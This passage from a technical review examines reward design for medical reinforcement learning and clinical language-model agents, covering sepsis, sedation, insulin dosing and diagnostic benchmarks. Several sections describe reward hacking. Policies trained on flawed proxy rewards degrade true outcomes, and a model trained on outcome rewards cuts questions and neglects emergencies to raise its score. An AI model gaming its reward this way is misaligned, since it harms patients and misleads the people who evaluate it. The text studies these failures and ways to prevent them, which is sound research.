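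A policy could therefore withhold the drug to improve the score, but this has not yet been shown. A direct test would be to train two policies on the same records, one with the full SOFA score and one without the part for heart and circulation, and compare the doses they recommend.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician

The most detailed criticism of the AI Clinician came from Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They re-created the method with 5,366 patients and examined its recommendations for one of them. Between hours 20 and 35, the patient's blood pressure was often below the recommended 65 mmHg, but the policy advised neither fluids nor vasopressors. They also warned that the original method could recommend vasopressors for patients with normal blood pressure.

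Jeter and colleagues partly blamed the reward. Fluids and vasopressors act on blood pressure within hours, but a reward for 90-day survival gives no credit for restoring it. They argued that this prevents the policy from learning when patients need these treatments.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the example came from a different model. Jeter and colleagues had used one-hour steps and included only patients who received both drugs. The patient was also unusual, because the doctors themselves had tolerated a pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor. The example is therefore weak evidence about the AI Clinician.

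In discussing the reward, Komorowski and colleagues cited trials in which the choice of blood pressure target made no difference to deaths. They also noted that treatments that improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels can worsen long-term survival. A policy rewarded for improving blood pressure might give too much fluid, as doctors already do.

A survival reward already penalizes untreated low blood pressure to the extent that low pressure kills patients. It therefore has the right objective, which is a good argument against replacing it with a reward for blood pressure. But survival is a single result that comes after many decisions, so it is hard to learn how each decision affected it. A small, carefully chosen intermediate reward could help with that.

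Jeter and colleagues also pointed to a worrying result in the original paper's own figures, where a policy of giving no drugs scored better than the doctors in most of 500 runs. Komorowski and colleagues replied that off-policy evaluation can score such a policy only on patients who received no drugs, and these were the healthiest. They added that the AI Clinician gives more vasopressor than doctors do, so it can't effectively be a no-treatment policy. That is true, but a policy that often disagrees with doctors about the sickest patients could still get its score mainly from easier cases. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the AI Clinician was nowhere near ready to direct treatment and called for prospective testing first.

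### Failures that a better reward would not fix

Several of the strange recommendations have little to do with the reward.

| What the policy recommended | Reward | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal treatment for the sickest patients (Gottesman and colleagues) | Survival | The records contain almost no untreated patients this ill |
| Different doses from doctors' at SOFA scores above 15 (Raghu and colleagues) | SOFA, lactate and survival | Few such patients; the reward may have contributed |
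| No treatment during hours of low blood pressure (Jeter and colleagues) | Survival | Disputed, and based on one patient in a re-created model |
| Putting too many patients on a breathing tube (Gottesman and colleagues) | Survival | The policy had no other treatment to choose |

The first failure comes from actions that are rare in the records. Suppose survival scores 100, death scores −100, and half of the sickest patients die despite full treatment. Treatment then scores 0 on average. No patient this ill went untreated, so the program has to estimate the score for not treating them, perhaps from untreated patients with milder illness, of whom only 10% died. That estimate is 80, so the program learns not to treat the sickest patients. The reward is correct, and a larger penalty for death would only widen the gap between the two scores.

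The AI Clinician limits this problem by choosing only among treatments that doctors gave fairly often. In 513 of its 750 states, more than 5% of the patients had received the treatment it recommends. The 2018 follow-up to Raghu's study used a similar reward but kept the policy closer to what doctors do.

Confounding is a separate problem that can bias the program's estimates even when the records contain plenty of treated and untreated patients. It can make vasopressors look harmful, just as it made antibiotics look dangerous for patients with a cough, and changing the reward won't correct that.

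Coarse time steps can distort the records too. Jeter and colleagues describe a patient whose blood pressure collapses and whose doctor restores it with a vasopressor within a single four-hour step. The summary of that step may show normal pressure and a dose of vasopressor, so the drug may appear to suit patients with normal pressure. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four hours is "quite coarse" and said that later versions might use shorter steps.

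How a program groups patients can matter just as much. Gottesman and colleagues sorted sepsis patients into 100 groups by computer, learned a policy, then repeated the process with different random starting points. The new policies chose the same treatment as the first only 26% of the time, even though the records and reward were the same.

### Relieving pain with and without a penalty for death

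*On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (Romero-Hernández and Camara, 2026) gives a cleaner comparison, because it trains two policies that differ in their reward. The study used records of 47,144 intensive care stays, and its policies choose hourly doses of painkillers and sedatives. Opioids relieve pain but can be dangerous for frail patients, so a policy rewarded only for reducing pain may give too much.

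They treated the problem as a POMDP with 22 observations each hour, such as blood pressure, blood test results and a pain score. A neural network condenses all observations and doses so far into a short list of numbers, which replaces the belief. The policy uses these numbers to choose doses of opioids, benzodiazepines and two other sedatives, propofol and dexmedetomidine. Training also penalizes departures from the doctors' doses, which keeps the policy away from treatments that very few patients received.

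For a stay of T hours, the reward for each hour has two terms:

−w(pain) × (pain score / highest possible score) / T
−w(death) in the last hour, if the patient dies in hospital or within 30 days of discharge

The first policy had a death weight of zero. The second had a death weight ten times its pain weight.

Romero-Hernández and Camara compared the policies by measuring how closely doctors' doses matched each one in stays not used for training. Death was slightly more common when doses were closer to the pain-only policy (a correlation of 0.119) and less common when they were closer to the second policy (−0.316). Closer agreement with either policy was also associated with less reported pain, more strongly for the second.

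The policies differed most for patients with many other illnesses. The pain-only policy gave them more opioids and less propofol, while the policy penalized for deaths did the opposite. Neither policy received the patients' diagnoses, so both must have responded to signs of frailty in the other measurements.

The change in doses is better evidence than the correlations with death, which may be confounded. For example, doctors may give dying patients large doses of opioids to keep them comfortable. Death rates would then be higher where treatment matched an opioid-heavy policy, even if the opioids caused no deaths. Romero-Hernández and Camara call their findings preliminary and list this kind of confounding among the limitations. The study suggests that adding a penalty for death changes how the policy treats frail patients, but it can't show that the change would save lives.

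The pain term counts reported pain. A heavily sedated patient may feel pain but report little of it, and the reward would count that as success. Because the term is divided by the length of the stay, an hour of severe pain also counts ten times as much in a one-day stay as in a ten-day stay.

Even with a weight of ten, the second policy can accept a higher risk of death in exchange for less pain. If the pain scale runs from 0 to 10, lowering the average score from 4 to 2 is worth 0.2 points, the same as avoiding a 2-percentage-point rise in the risk of death. Few patients or doctors would accept one extra death per 50 patients for that much pain relief. Romero-Hernández and Camara say they set weights like this one by looking at how well the networks fitted the validation data, but that fit can't measure how much pain relief is worth.

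The death penalty is also weaker than it looks. The designers gave death a larger weight than pain so that a death would always outweigh any possible pain relief, but training used a discount factor of 0.99 per hour. At the start of a one-week stay, a death at the end counts for about 1.9 points instead of 10, while constant severe pain counts for at most 0.5. For a 15-day stay, the two are equal. In longer stays, early decisions can favour pain relief over survival, although survival counts for more as the end approaches.

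### Changing the reward on purpose

Romero-Hernández and Camara left a full sensitivity analysis for later work. Zhao (2026) thinks such an analysis belongs among the main results. In the review *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao sets out six levels of evidence for medical policies, from a sensible statement of the problem to monitoring after a hospital starts using the system, and concludes that most studies stop at the early levels, where a policy does well on old records.

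Zhao advises against relying on a large penalty to enforce a rule that doctors must never break, because the policy can accept the penalty in return for a larger expected reward. Suppose survival is worth 100 points, death −100, and a forbidden dose subtracts another 50. If the model wrongly predicts that the dose raises the chance of survival by 30 percentage points, the predicted benefit is 60 points, which outweighs the penalty, so the policy gives the dose. A hard constraint removes the dose from the list of actions, so that mistake can't affect the choice.

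For everything else, Zhao wants researchers to list each part of the reward, say who chose it, and vary the important weights. Zhao argues that sensitivity to the reward should be "a primary analysis rather than a minor ablation". If a small change in the weights leads to a very different policy, Zhao thinks the study has found a problem with the reward and shouldn't call any policy the best.

For the sedation study, this would mean training policies with death weights of perhaps 3, 10, 30 and 100 times the pain weight, and reporting how the opioid doses for frail patients change. Each set of weights would also need several training runs. In the sepsis experiment by Gottesman and colleagues, changing only the random starting point altered about three-quarters of the recommendations, so researchers who ran each reward only once could easily mistake chance for an effect of the weights.

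## Controlled experiments with imperfect rewards

Hospital records couldn't show whether a policy would withhold vasopressors to improve a SOFA score, because the policy had never treated any of the patients in them. In a simulator, researchers can let a policy treat thousands of simulated patients and observe its choices. They define both the proxy reward used for training and the true objective used to judge the result, so they can measure how far the two diverge. If they train another policy on the true objective, they can also estimate how much of the shortfall comes from the proxy and how much from the difficulty of the task.

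However, simulated patients respond only according to the simulator's equations, and the objective is "true" only because the researchers chose to score by it. In two studies of insulin dosing, researchers made opposite choices about which objective to score by.

### Insulin dosing scored by health and by cost

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, so they must take it as a drug. Too little leaves their blood sugar high, and too much can push it dangerously low. Both studies used the same FDA-approved simulator of these patients. Every five minutes, the policy receives the last four hours of blood sugar readings and insulin doses and chooses the next dose.

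Pan and colleagues used this task for one of their nine flawed rewards. They trained policies to minimize a measure of health risk and then scored them on cost, counting $1,350 for an emergency visit for low blood sugar and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. Larger neural networks reduced the risk more than smaller ones, but they gave more insulin and their treatment cost more overall. Pan and colleagues took cost as the true objective because a patient with little money may prefer the cheapest treatment to the safest.

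In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) swapped the two scores, training policies on cost and evaluating them on health risk. Their trusted policy imitates a standard insulin controller that the simulator's designers had tuned.

| Policy | Health score in thousands (closer to zero is better) |
|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −72.6 |
| Trained on cost alone | −599.0 |
| Trained on cost but kept close to the trusted policy | −47.6 |
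| Trained on health risk | −43.4 |

Training on cost alone made the health score eight times worse than the trusted policy's. A later study, *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026), gives the formulas for both rewards, which show why. At each reading, the cost reward subtracts $0.32 per unit of insulin, plus about $0.13 if blood sugar is below 70 mg/dL. It subtracts nothing for high blood sugar. The only other penalty is an enormous one if the patient dies, so the best possible total is zero, and a policy can get close to it by giving hardly any insulin.

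The health reward subtracts about 25 points for a blood sugar reading of 70, 3.5 for 180, 30 for 300 and 106 for 600, plus 10 points per unit of insulin. If Laidlaw and colleagues scored their policies with this formula over the same 20 simulated days, the cost-trained policy lost about 104 points per reading. The formula would subtract the same amount for a steady blood sugar of about 590, more than three times the top of the healthy range.

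The two studies therefore swap which reward is the proxy and which is the true one, and each reward looks like a bad proxy for the other. A real patient cares about both health and cost. At $100,000 per QALY, a unit of insulin costs what 100 seconds of full health are worth, so the cost-trained policy would clearly do badly on an objective that combined the two. The larger networks in the earlier study, which spent more on insulin and reduced the risk, might well look good on that objective. The cost reward is also a poor measure of cost, since very high blood sugar puts people in hospital too. When a paper reports that a policy did badly by the "true" reward, it therefore helps to check what that reward leaves out.

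Five of Pan and colleagues' nine flawed rewards produced policies that did worse by the true objective. In four of those five, all except insulin, the true score dropped suddenly once the network reached a certain size. A designer who tested only small networks and extrapolated would have missed those drops. Most of the flawed rewards were also strongly correlated with the true one, so a high correlation didn't make them safe to train on.

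### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that a trusted policy produces. They say reward hacking happens when training on such a proxy leads to a policy that scores lower than the trusted one on the true reward. The correlation fails because the new policy reaches situations that the trusted policy almost never did, such as a blood sugar of 590.

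Their remedy subtracts a penalty for reaching such situations. Let r be the correlation between the two rewards, and measure each improvement over the trusted policy in standard deviations. They prove that

true improvement ≥ (1/r) × [proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Here χ² measures how much the two policies differ in how often each combination of situation and dose occurs. It is zero if these frequencies match, and it grows quickly when the new policy often leads to combinations that were rare under the trusted one.

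Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the trusted policy leaves blood sugar above 300 in 1% of readings. If a new policy raises that to 2%, χ² is at least 0.01, and the proxy score has to improve by more than 0.06 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any true improvement. If the new policy raises it to 20%, χ² is at least 3.6 and the proxy score has to improve by more than 1.15 standard deviations, so lower treatment costs are much weaker evidence of better treatment.

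A designer could instead penalize differences between the two policies' doses, a kind of penalty engineers commonly use when training language models. In the insulin task, the best result with this penalty was −73.4, no better than the trusted policy's −72.6, because slightly smaller doses every five minutes can add up to a very different blood sugar. Penalizing differences in both the doses and the situations reached gave −47.6, which closed 86% of the gap between the trusted policy and the one trained on health risk.

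The strength of the penalty matters a lot. A penalty ten times weaker than the best one gave −127.0, and one five times stronger gave −113.3, both worse than the trusted policy. Laidlaw and colleagues found the best strength by comparing true scores, which a hospital couldn't do. But their theory suggests a strength based on r, which a hospital could estimate by asking clinicians to score a sample of past treatment.

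### Repairing a reward or writing one from a description

In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) correct the reward instead of making the policy stay close to its starting point, which limits improvement when that starting point is poor. They train a policy on the flawed reward and pair its treatment records with those of a reference policy, which doesn't have to be good. A judge picks the better record in each pair. A program then learns a correction to add to the reward, and the cycle repeats.

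Many corrections would fit the judge's choices, so the method is designed to keep them small. When the original reward already ranked a pair of records correctly, the correction stays near zero. When the ranking was wrong, the method lowers the worse record's score and leaves the better record's score unchanged. This works best when the original reward scores bad behaviour too highly. The cost reward also scores some good behaviour too low, because it penalizes insulin that patients need, but the method still did better than the alternatives on that task.

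On four tasks, including insulin, policies trained on the repaired rewards matched or beat those from every other method, including learning a reward from scratch, and beat the reference policy each time. Each result is an average of only three training runs. On the insulin task, training much longer on the repaired reward eventually made the patients' health worse again, so the repair had left errors that a more thoroughly trained policy could exploit.

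The judgments in these experiments came from the true reward, with some random mistakes added. A doctor would find making them much harder, because each insulin record covers 20 days and 5,760 doses.

Someone without a simulator could describe the goal in words and ask a language model to write the reward. The 2026 study by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this with Gemini 3 and compared it with a method based on choices, in which one copy of the model plays the person with the goal and another plays a facilitator. They agree on a few measurable features, such as time with high blood sugar. The model then chooses between pairs of imagined outcomes, and a program calculates each feature's weight from those choices.

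The researchers evaluated each reward by ranking 500 simulated records by it and by the true reward, then measuring how well the two rankings agreed. Agreement is 1 if the rankings are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Description of the goal | How the model produced the reward | Agreement with health reward | Agreement with cost reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wrote it directly | 0.16 | −0.20 |
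| Realistic | Wrote it directly | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| Realistic | Chose between imagined outcomes | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Very detailed | Wrote it directly | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Very detailed | Chose between imagined outcomes | 0.84 | 0.95 |

For the health reward, even a very detailed description hardly helped when the model wrote the formula directly. Having the model choose between outcomes helped much more, perhaps because it is easier to say which of two patients did better than to write a formula with the right weights. But in a simulated epidemic with a realistic description, the rewards from both methods tended to rank records in the opposite order to one of the two true rewards, with agreements of −0.37 and −0.43.

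The study measured rankings and didn't train policies on the new rewards. Its 500 records came from policies at various stages of training on the true reward, so they may include few of the extreme situations that a policy trained on a flawed reward would reach. The insulin results show that two rewards can agree on ordinary treatment and disagree badly once training begins. An agreement of 0.85 is encouraging but doesn't show that the reward is safe to train on.

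### Patients who differ from those in training

Even a well-designed reward or safety limit can fail on patients who differ from those used in training. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested eight training methods that maximize reward while keeping the expected amount of unsafe treatment below a limit. Policies that met the limit on the simulated training patients often broke safety requirements on new ones, whose bodies absorbed and responded to insulin differently.

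Their remedy is a check that runs while the policy is treating a patient. It predicts the patient's blood sugar after each of the doses the policy is most likely to choose, then makes the policy less likely to choose those predicted to lead to unsafe levels. For two of the stronger methods, this increased the time patients spent in the healthy range by 13–14%. The check mostly acts as a penalty, so the policy can still choose a discouraged dose. Below 60 mg/dL, it becomes a hard constraint that blocks all insulin and gives the patient carbohydrate.

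### Three tasks with a known best policy

A policy can also neglect rare patients even when the reward is correct. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) trained a language model on three simulated tasks in which it asks questions and then commits to an action.

| Task | Hidden state | Findings to ask about | Final actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refilling a blood pressure drug or an anti-inflammatory painkiller | No, moderate or high severity | 12 | 5, such as approving the refill or changing the dose |
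| Diagnosing chest or abdominal pain | No, moderate or high severity | 18 | 5, up to emergency treatment |
| Dosing a blood thinner | Nine combinations of clotting and bleeding risk | 6 | 3: none, reduced or full |

Each case begins with almost no information. The model asks about one finding at a time, and the simulator answers whether it is present. The reward is

R = U(true state, final action) − 0.03 × number of questions

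where U is a table of scores that Murphy and Saenz set by hand. In one emergency, a patient has acute chest pain. The best policy asks about troponin (a blood marker of heart damage), the electrocardiogram, severe breathlessness and low blood pressure, then chooses emergency treatment. That action scores 0.95, and the four questions bring the total down to 0.83.

Murphy and Saenz know every probability and score, so a program can compute the exact best policy. In the diagnostic task, this policy asks 3.9 questions on average and scores 0.161 more than always taking the same action without asking anything, so asking helps. Researchers can compare a trained model's whole conversation and final answer with those of the best policy.

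The model was MedGemma, a medical language model that is small by current standards, with four billion parameters. It produced eight conversations for each training case, and training made the conversations with above-average rewards more likely. Murphy and Saenz then tested each trained model on 60 new cases, with 12 conversations per case.

### A higher average and worse care in emergencies

In outcome-only training, the model receives the reward above at the end of the conversation and nothing else. These are the results for the diagnostic task:

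| Training | Average score | Average score in high-risk cases | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.160 | 2.5 |
| Outcome only | 0.285 | 0.098 | 1.8 |
| With credit for reducing uncertainty | 0.313 | 0.157 | 2.1 |

The outcome-only and credit rows average three training runs each. Outcome-only training raised the average score by 0.034. More than half of that gain, about 0.02, came from asking 0.7 fewer questions on average, although the best policy asks many more. In one abdominal emergency, the best policy asks four questions, orders emergency treatment and scores 0.83. After outcome-only training, the model most often asked one question and admitted the patient, scoring 0.17.

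Only two of the 60 test cases were high-risk. Their average score fell by 0.062, which lowers the overall average by just 0.002. Asking an average of 0.1 fewer questions per patient more than offsets that. Even if the model lost a full point in every high-risk case, it could recover the loss by asking roughly one fewer question in each case.

Outcome-only training improved the model by the task's own score. The reward isn't misspecified, because the policy that scores highest under it investigates emergencies properly, but the model made an easy improvement and stopped well short of that policy. Murphy and Saenz attribute this to how the reward is delivered. As with the survival reward for sepsis, a single total at the end doesn't show which step helped, while each question left out avoids a 0.03 penalty. Anyone who thinks the decline in high-risk cases outweighs the better average also has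 to explain why the table of scores doesn't already give emergencies enough weight.

The decline is uncertain because there were only two high-risk cases. Murphy and Saenz also counted the cases in which at least one of the 12 conversations came within 0.03 of the best policy's score. The untrained model reached this threshold in one of the two high-risk cases. Two of the three outcome-only runs also reached it in one case, and the third reached it in neither, so the average share across the three runs was 0.33. This illustrates how performance on a rare group can decline unnoticed, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens.

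### Credit for reducing uncertainty

To encourage better questions, Murphy and Saenz add a reward during training for each answer that makes the hidden state clearer. They measure uncertainty by entropy,

H = −Σ p ln p

which is zero when the model's belief gives one state a probability of 1 and largest when every state is equally likely. The credit for an answer is λ times the fall in H, where λ sets its weight. They leave the credit out when they test the model, so it can help only by leading to better conversations under the original reward.

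In the diagnostic task, with λ at 0.2, the average score rose to 0.313, and the high-risk score stayed close to the untrained model's. Each method was run three times, and the methods' scores overlap, so the higher average could be due to chance. The evidence of improvement is stronger for the 35 moderate cases, where extra findings often change the right action. The share of these cases with at least one near-best conversation rose from 38% with outcome-only training to 67%. But the model still asked only 1.1 to 1.5 questions in high-risk cases, far fewer than the best policy.

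The credits add up in a simple way. If uncertainty falls from 1.0 to 0.7 and then to 0.4, the model earns 0.3λ twice, and the 0.7 in the middle cancels out. For any conversation,

total credit = λ × (starting uncertainty − final uncertainty)

The model can therefore earn credit for becoming more certain even when this doesn't improve the decision. The same fault favoured a needless lactate test in the sepsis example. If λ were as large relative to a scan's 1-point penalty as it was to a question's penalty in the diagnostic task, the model would earn an average of 2.4 points of credit for scanning a patient with a 60% chance of pneumonia, although she should get antibiotics whatever the scan shows.

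For the woman at 5%, a positive scan raises the probability of pneumonia to 32%, which raises the uncertainty from 0.20 to 0.63. A positive result therefore loses credit, although it would get her treated. A negative result earns some credit without changing her treatment. On average, the scan still earns a little credit. Murphy and Saenz acknowledge that their credit rewards certainty instead of better decisions, and suggest rewarding the chance that an answer changes the best action.

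### Why potential-based shaping is different

The credit takes its inspiration from potential-based shaping, the 1999 method behind the reward shaping described earlier, in which the extra points cancel out. The designer gives every state a number, called its potential, and adds to the reward at each step

γ × potential of next state − potential of current state

Without discounting, these additions add up to the final potential minus the starting potential. The designer sets the potential to zero at the end of every episode, so the total depends only on where the episode started. No policy can increase it, so the best policy stays the same.

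The uncertainty credit follows this pattern until the last step. Its potential is −λH, but conversations end with different amounts of uncertainty, so a model can increase its credit by asking more questions. To make the credit potential-based shaping, a designer would have to add λ times the remaining uncertainty to the reward when the model commits to an action. Hasty and careful conversations about the same patient would then receive the same total credit.

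In this experiment, that correction would also remove the benefit. The training method compares the total rewards of eight conversations about the same case, so adding the same amount to all eight changes nothing. The credit helped by reducing the net penalty for informative questions, which offset the tendency to ask too few. It didn't help by showing the model which question had been useful, since training still used one total per conversation. A reward that was slightly wrong on purpose seems to have trained a better model than the right one. That can work if the designer knows which way the model errs and by roughly how much.

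### How much credit to give

The blood thinner task shows what happens when λ, the weight on the credit, is wrong. A useful question in this task lowers the uncertainty by about 0.33, so λ must be at least about 0.09 for the credit to offset the 0.03 penalty. Murphy and Saenz tried weights above and below that value, with one training run for each.

| λ | Net reward for a typical question during training | Questions | Conversations with only one question | Average score |
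|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (outcome only) | −0.03 | 1.4 | 91% | −0.012 |
| 0.03 | −0.02 | 1.2 | 93% | −0.010 |
| 0.1 | About 0 | 2.7 | 62% | −0.036 |
| 0.2 | +0.04 | 4.1 | 31% | −0.091 |

The best policy asks 2.8 questions on average. At a weight of 0.2, the model earned a net reward for almost any question, whether or not the answer mattered, and it asked far too many. At a weight of 0.1, the average was nearly right, but the model was mostly asking either too little or nearly everything. If 62% of conversations had one question, the others must have averaged more than five, in a task with only six findings.

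This may be why the score was lower than the untrained model's −0.022 even though the number of questions looked better. There was also little to gain, because the best policy beats the best fixed action by only 0.075 in this task. A designer can calculate that difference before training and leave out the credit if it is small.

The right weight also depends on the task. With a weight of 0.2, the model asked 2.1 questions in the diagnosis task, when it should have asked nearly four. With the same weight in the dosing task, it asked 4.1 when it should have asked about three.

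### Training after good examples

Developers usually train a model on worked examples before they use reinforcement learning. In the refill task, Murphy and Saenz first trained the model on 800 example conversations, then continued training it with rewards.

| Training | Average score | Average score in high-risk cases | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.386 | 0.151 | 2.2 |
| Examples only | 0.318 | 0.195 | 2.8 |
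| Examples, then outcome only | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.3 |
| Examples, then uncertainty credit | 0.415 | 0.043 | 1.6 |

Training on the examples made the model ask more questions, which helped high-risk patients but lowered the overall average score, mainly because the model investigated healthy people too much. Reinforcement learning then raised the average by cutting questions, but the high-risk score fell below the untrained model's. Early in training, the version with uncertainty credit still scored 0.205 in high-risk cases, while the outcome-only version had dropped to −0.007. This difference disappeared with further training. Seven of the 60 test cases were high-risk, which is better than two, but each row comes from a single run.

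Murphy and Saenz also tested whether rewards could compensate for missing examples. They removed 70% of the high-risk examples from the diagnostic set and tested the resulting model on 200 cases, 14 of them high-risk. It scored well overall, at 0.337, but −0.285 in the high-risk cases. Training with uncertainty credit eliminated the model's worst responses to high-risk cases and raised its score on them to 0.092. However, it lowered the overall average to 0.236 and reduced the number of high-risk cases with at least one near-best conversation from all 14 to two.

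When every high-risk example was removed, the model never chose emergency treatment in any test conversation. Reinforcement learning can make a response more common only if the model sometimes produces it, so in that case a designer has to add examples before changing the reward.

Another method trains question-asking and the final decision separately, and rewards questions for how well they reveal the hidden state. In diagnosis, it reached a high-risk score of 0.248 partway through training, with 4.4 questions per case, but Murphy and Saenz chose that point by looking at the test cases. By the end of training, the score was 0.158, with 5.0 questions per case. At the earlier point, the model was also asking low-risk patients so many questions that the share of their cases with a near-best conversation had fallen from 48% to 4%.

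### Checking high-risk patients separately

A separate score for high-risk patients is informative only if the test includes enough of them. If a model mishandles one emergency in ten, a test with two emergencies will miss the problem 81% of the time, and a test with 30 will miss it 4% of the time. At the rate in the diagnostic test set, a random sample would need 900 cases to include 30 emergencies. Testers can instead generate 30 emergencies in a simulator or select them from hospital records. They can then recover the overall average by weighting each group's score by how common the group is.

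Safety should also be judged by the average score rather than the best of several attempts, because a patient gets only one conversation. A model that handles an emergency well only 10% of the time has a 72% chance of doing so at least once in 12 conversations. After reinforcement learning in the refill task, every high-risk case still had at least one near-best conversation, even though the average high-risk score had fallen sharply.

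A test that covers only one danger can also give a high score to a model that is biased towards guarding against it. In the dosing task, the model that asked the fewest questions, 1.2 on average, scored highest for patients at high risk of a clot because it tended to treat aggressively with little checking. The same approach endangers patients who are likely to bleed. A test of a blood thinner policy therefore needs a separate score for patients at high risk of bleeding, and a test of an emergency policy needs one for patients who should go home.

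Murphy and Saenz invented their patients and scores, and no clinician has checked the scores. Their figures can't show how often a hospital system would fail in these ways. They plan to repeat the main comparisons with a 27-billion-parameter model, more high-risk cases and a clinician who reviews the conversations without knowing how each model was trained.

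## Language-model agents: how test costs enter training and scoring

Unlike Murphy and Saenz, most researchers who train or test language models on diagnosis start from real cases that doctors have already solved. Nobody knows the best policy for those cases, and researchers have to take the test penalty from a price list or set it using their own judgement.

### Turning a published case into a series of requests

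A case report gives the symptoms, test results and diagnosis together, so the reader makes no decisions about testing. The Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, built at Microsoft and described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), hides most of this information and releases it only on request. It uses 304 difficult cases that the New England Journal of Medicine published between 2017 and 2025.

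Each case opens with two or three sentences. In one case, a 29-year-old woman is in hospital with a sore throat, and swelling and bleeding near a tonsil, and antibiotics haven't helped. A doctor or a model can then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis, which ends the case. A second language model, the Gatekeeper, holds the full report and reveals a finding only in reply to a specific request. For example, it answers a request for a complete blood count but not one for "blood work", which is too vague.

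Many requests were for tests that weren't in the original report. At first the Gatekeeper replied that the result wasn't available, but this hinted that the test wasn't relevant to the diagnosis. It now invents a result that fits the rest of the case. Doctors reviewed 508 of its replies, flagged eight as possible problems and found none that gave away the diagnosis. A result invented to fit the case is less likely to be a false alarm than a real one, so over-testing probably does less harm in the benchmark than it would on a ward.

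A third model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and counts it as correct if treatment would be largely the same. Each case costs $300 per visit plus the price of each test, taken mostly from one large American health system's 2023 price list. A visit covers any number of questions in a row and ends when the agent orders a test. Ten questions before the first test therefore cost $300 in visit fees, while one question before it and one after it cost $600, even though a doctor at the bedside could ask the later question at no extra charge.

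### What doctors and models scored in 2025

Nori and colleagues tested 21 American and British doctors, several plain language models, and a system called MAI-DxO. In MAI-DxO, one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to expensive tests of little value, and one checks the panel's work. The system relies on instructions alone, with no reward function or further training.

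| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3 and a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a starting point and not a measure of what current models can do.

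The doctors saw only the 56 newest cases, while the models' scores cover all 304. This difference doesn't explain the gap, because the models tended to do better on those 56 cases than on the full set. But the doctors were all generalists, and they could not use search engines, colleagues or textbooks. Nori and colleagues banned searching because the answers are online, and they acknowledge that a generalist might refer such patients to a specialist.

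One case shows how the panel saved money. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Plain o3 ordered a brain MRI and other expensive tests for suspected antibiotic poisoning, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, then confirmed the answer with a blood test, for a total of $795.

The benchmark reports accuracy and cost separately, like the cost-accuracy frontier for blood tests, so a hospital still has to decide how much to spend for each extra correct diagnosis. Removing the budget from MAI-DxO adds $2,339 per case and raises accuracy by 2 percentage points, or about six cases in 304, which works out to roughly $117,000 per extra correct diagnosis. At $100,000 per QALY, the extra spending makes sense only if these diagnoses add an average of at least about 1.2 QALYs each. Some would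 add far more and others very little, but the benchmark scores every correct diagnosis the same.

### Subtracting a share of the highest price

Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveMedAgent*, put the price into the reward. Their system leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small separate network to decide whether to request more evidence or stop. The score for a case is

1 / (rank of the correct diagnosis) − λ × the sum of (price of each test / price of the most expensive test)

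The first term is 1 if the correct diagnosis comes first on the model's list and 0.5 if it comes second. The main experiments set λ at 0.5, so ordering the most expensive test subtracts 0.5 points, the same amount gained by moving the correct diagnosis from second place to first. That test is worth ordering only when it gains more than 0.5 points, for instance by moving the correct diagnosis from third place to first.

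Dividing by the highest price means that adding a more expensive option lowers the penalty for all the others. Suppose the most expensive option is a magnified skin examination at $250, with a penalty of 0.5 points. If the hospital adds a $1,500 biopsy to the menu, the penalty for the skin examination falls to 0.08 points, although neither its price nor its value to the patient has changed. A designer who extends the menu this way has to set λ again.

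On image-based quiz cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, GPT-4o with the trained network got 48.3% right at an average cost of $721. With all the evidence, it got 46.7% right at $1,125. The accuracy difference is well within chance, but the 36% saving is substantial. Across all their experiments, Ma and colleagues found 175 cases that the system got right with selected evidence and the model got wrong with all the evidence. Judging the net effect also requires the number of cases where the reverse happened. In a test on 200 cases with irrelevant evidence mixed in, 42 were answered correctly only with selective testing and 18 only with all the evidence.

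They also varied λ in a separate experiment:

| λ | Correct | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5% | $788 |
| 0.5 | 62.1% | $714 |
| 5 | 61.4% | $415 |
| 10 | 60.9% | $298 |

At a λ of 5, ordering the most expensive test subtracts 5 points from the score, and no test can add as much as 1, so the best policy would never order that test. Yet accuracy hardly fell. Perhaps expensive tests seldom changed the answer in these cases, or perhaps the penalty only weakly affects which tests the network orders, since the network learns by imitating recorded choices and gives more weight to those that scored well.

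An average like 61.4% could also hide a serious loss in a few patients. Ma and colleagues warn that a policy could learn to skip expensive evidence in rare or unclear cases and "look efficient while delaying necessary escalation". When they sorted 48 of the system's failures by cause, the most common was stopping too early, with 14 cases.

### Expected information minus cost

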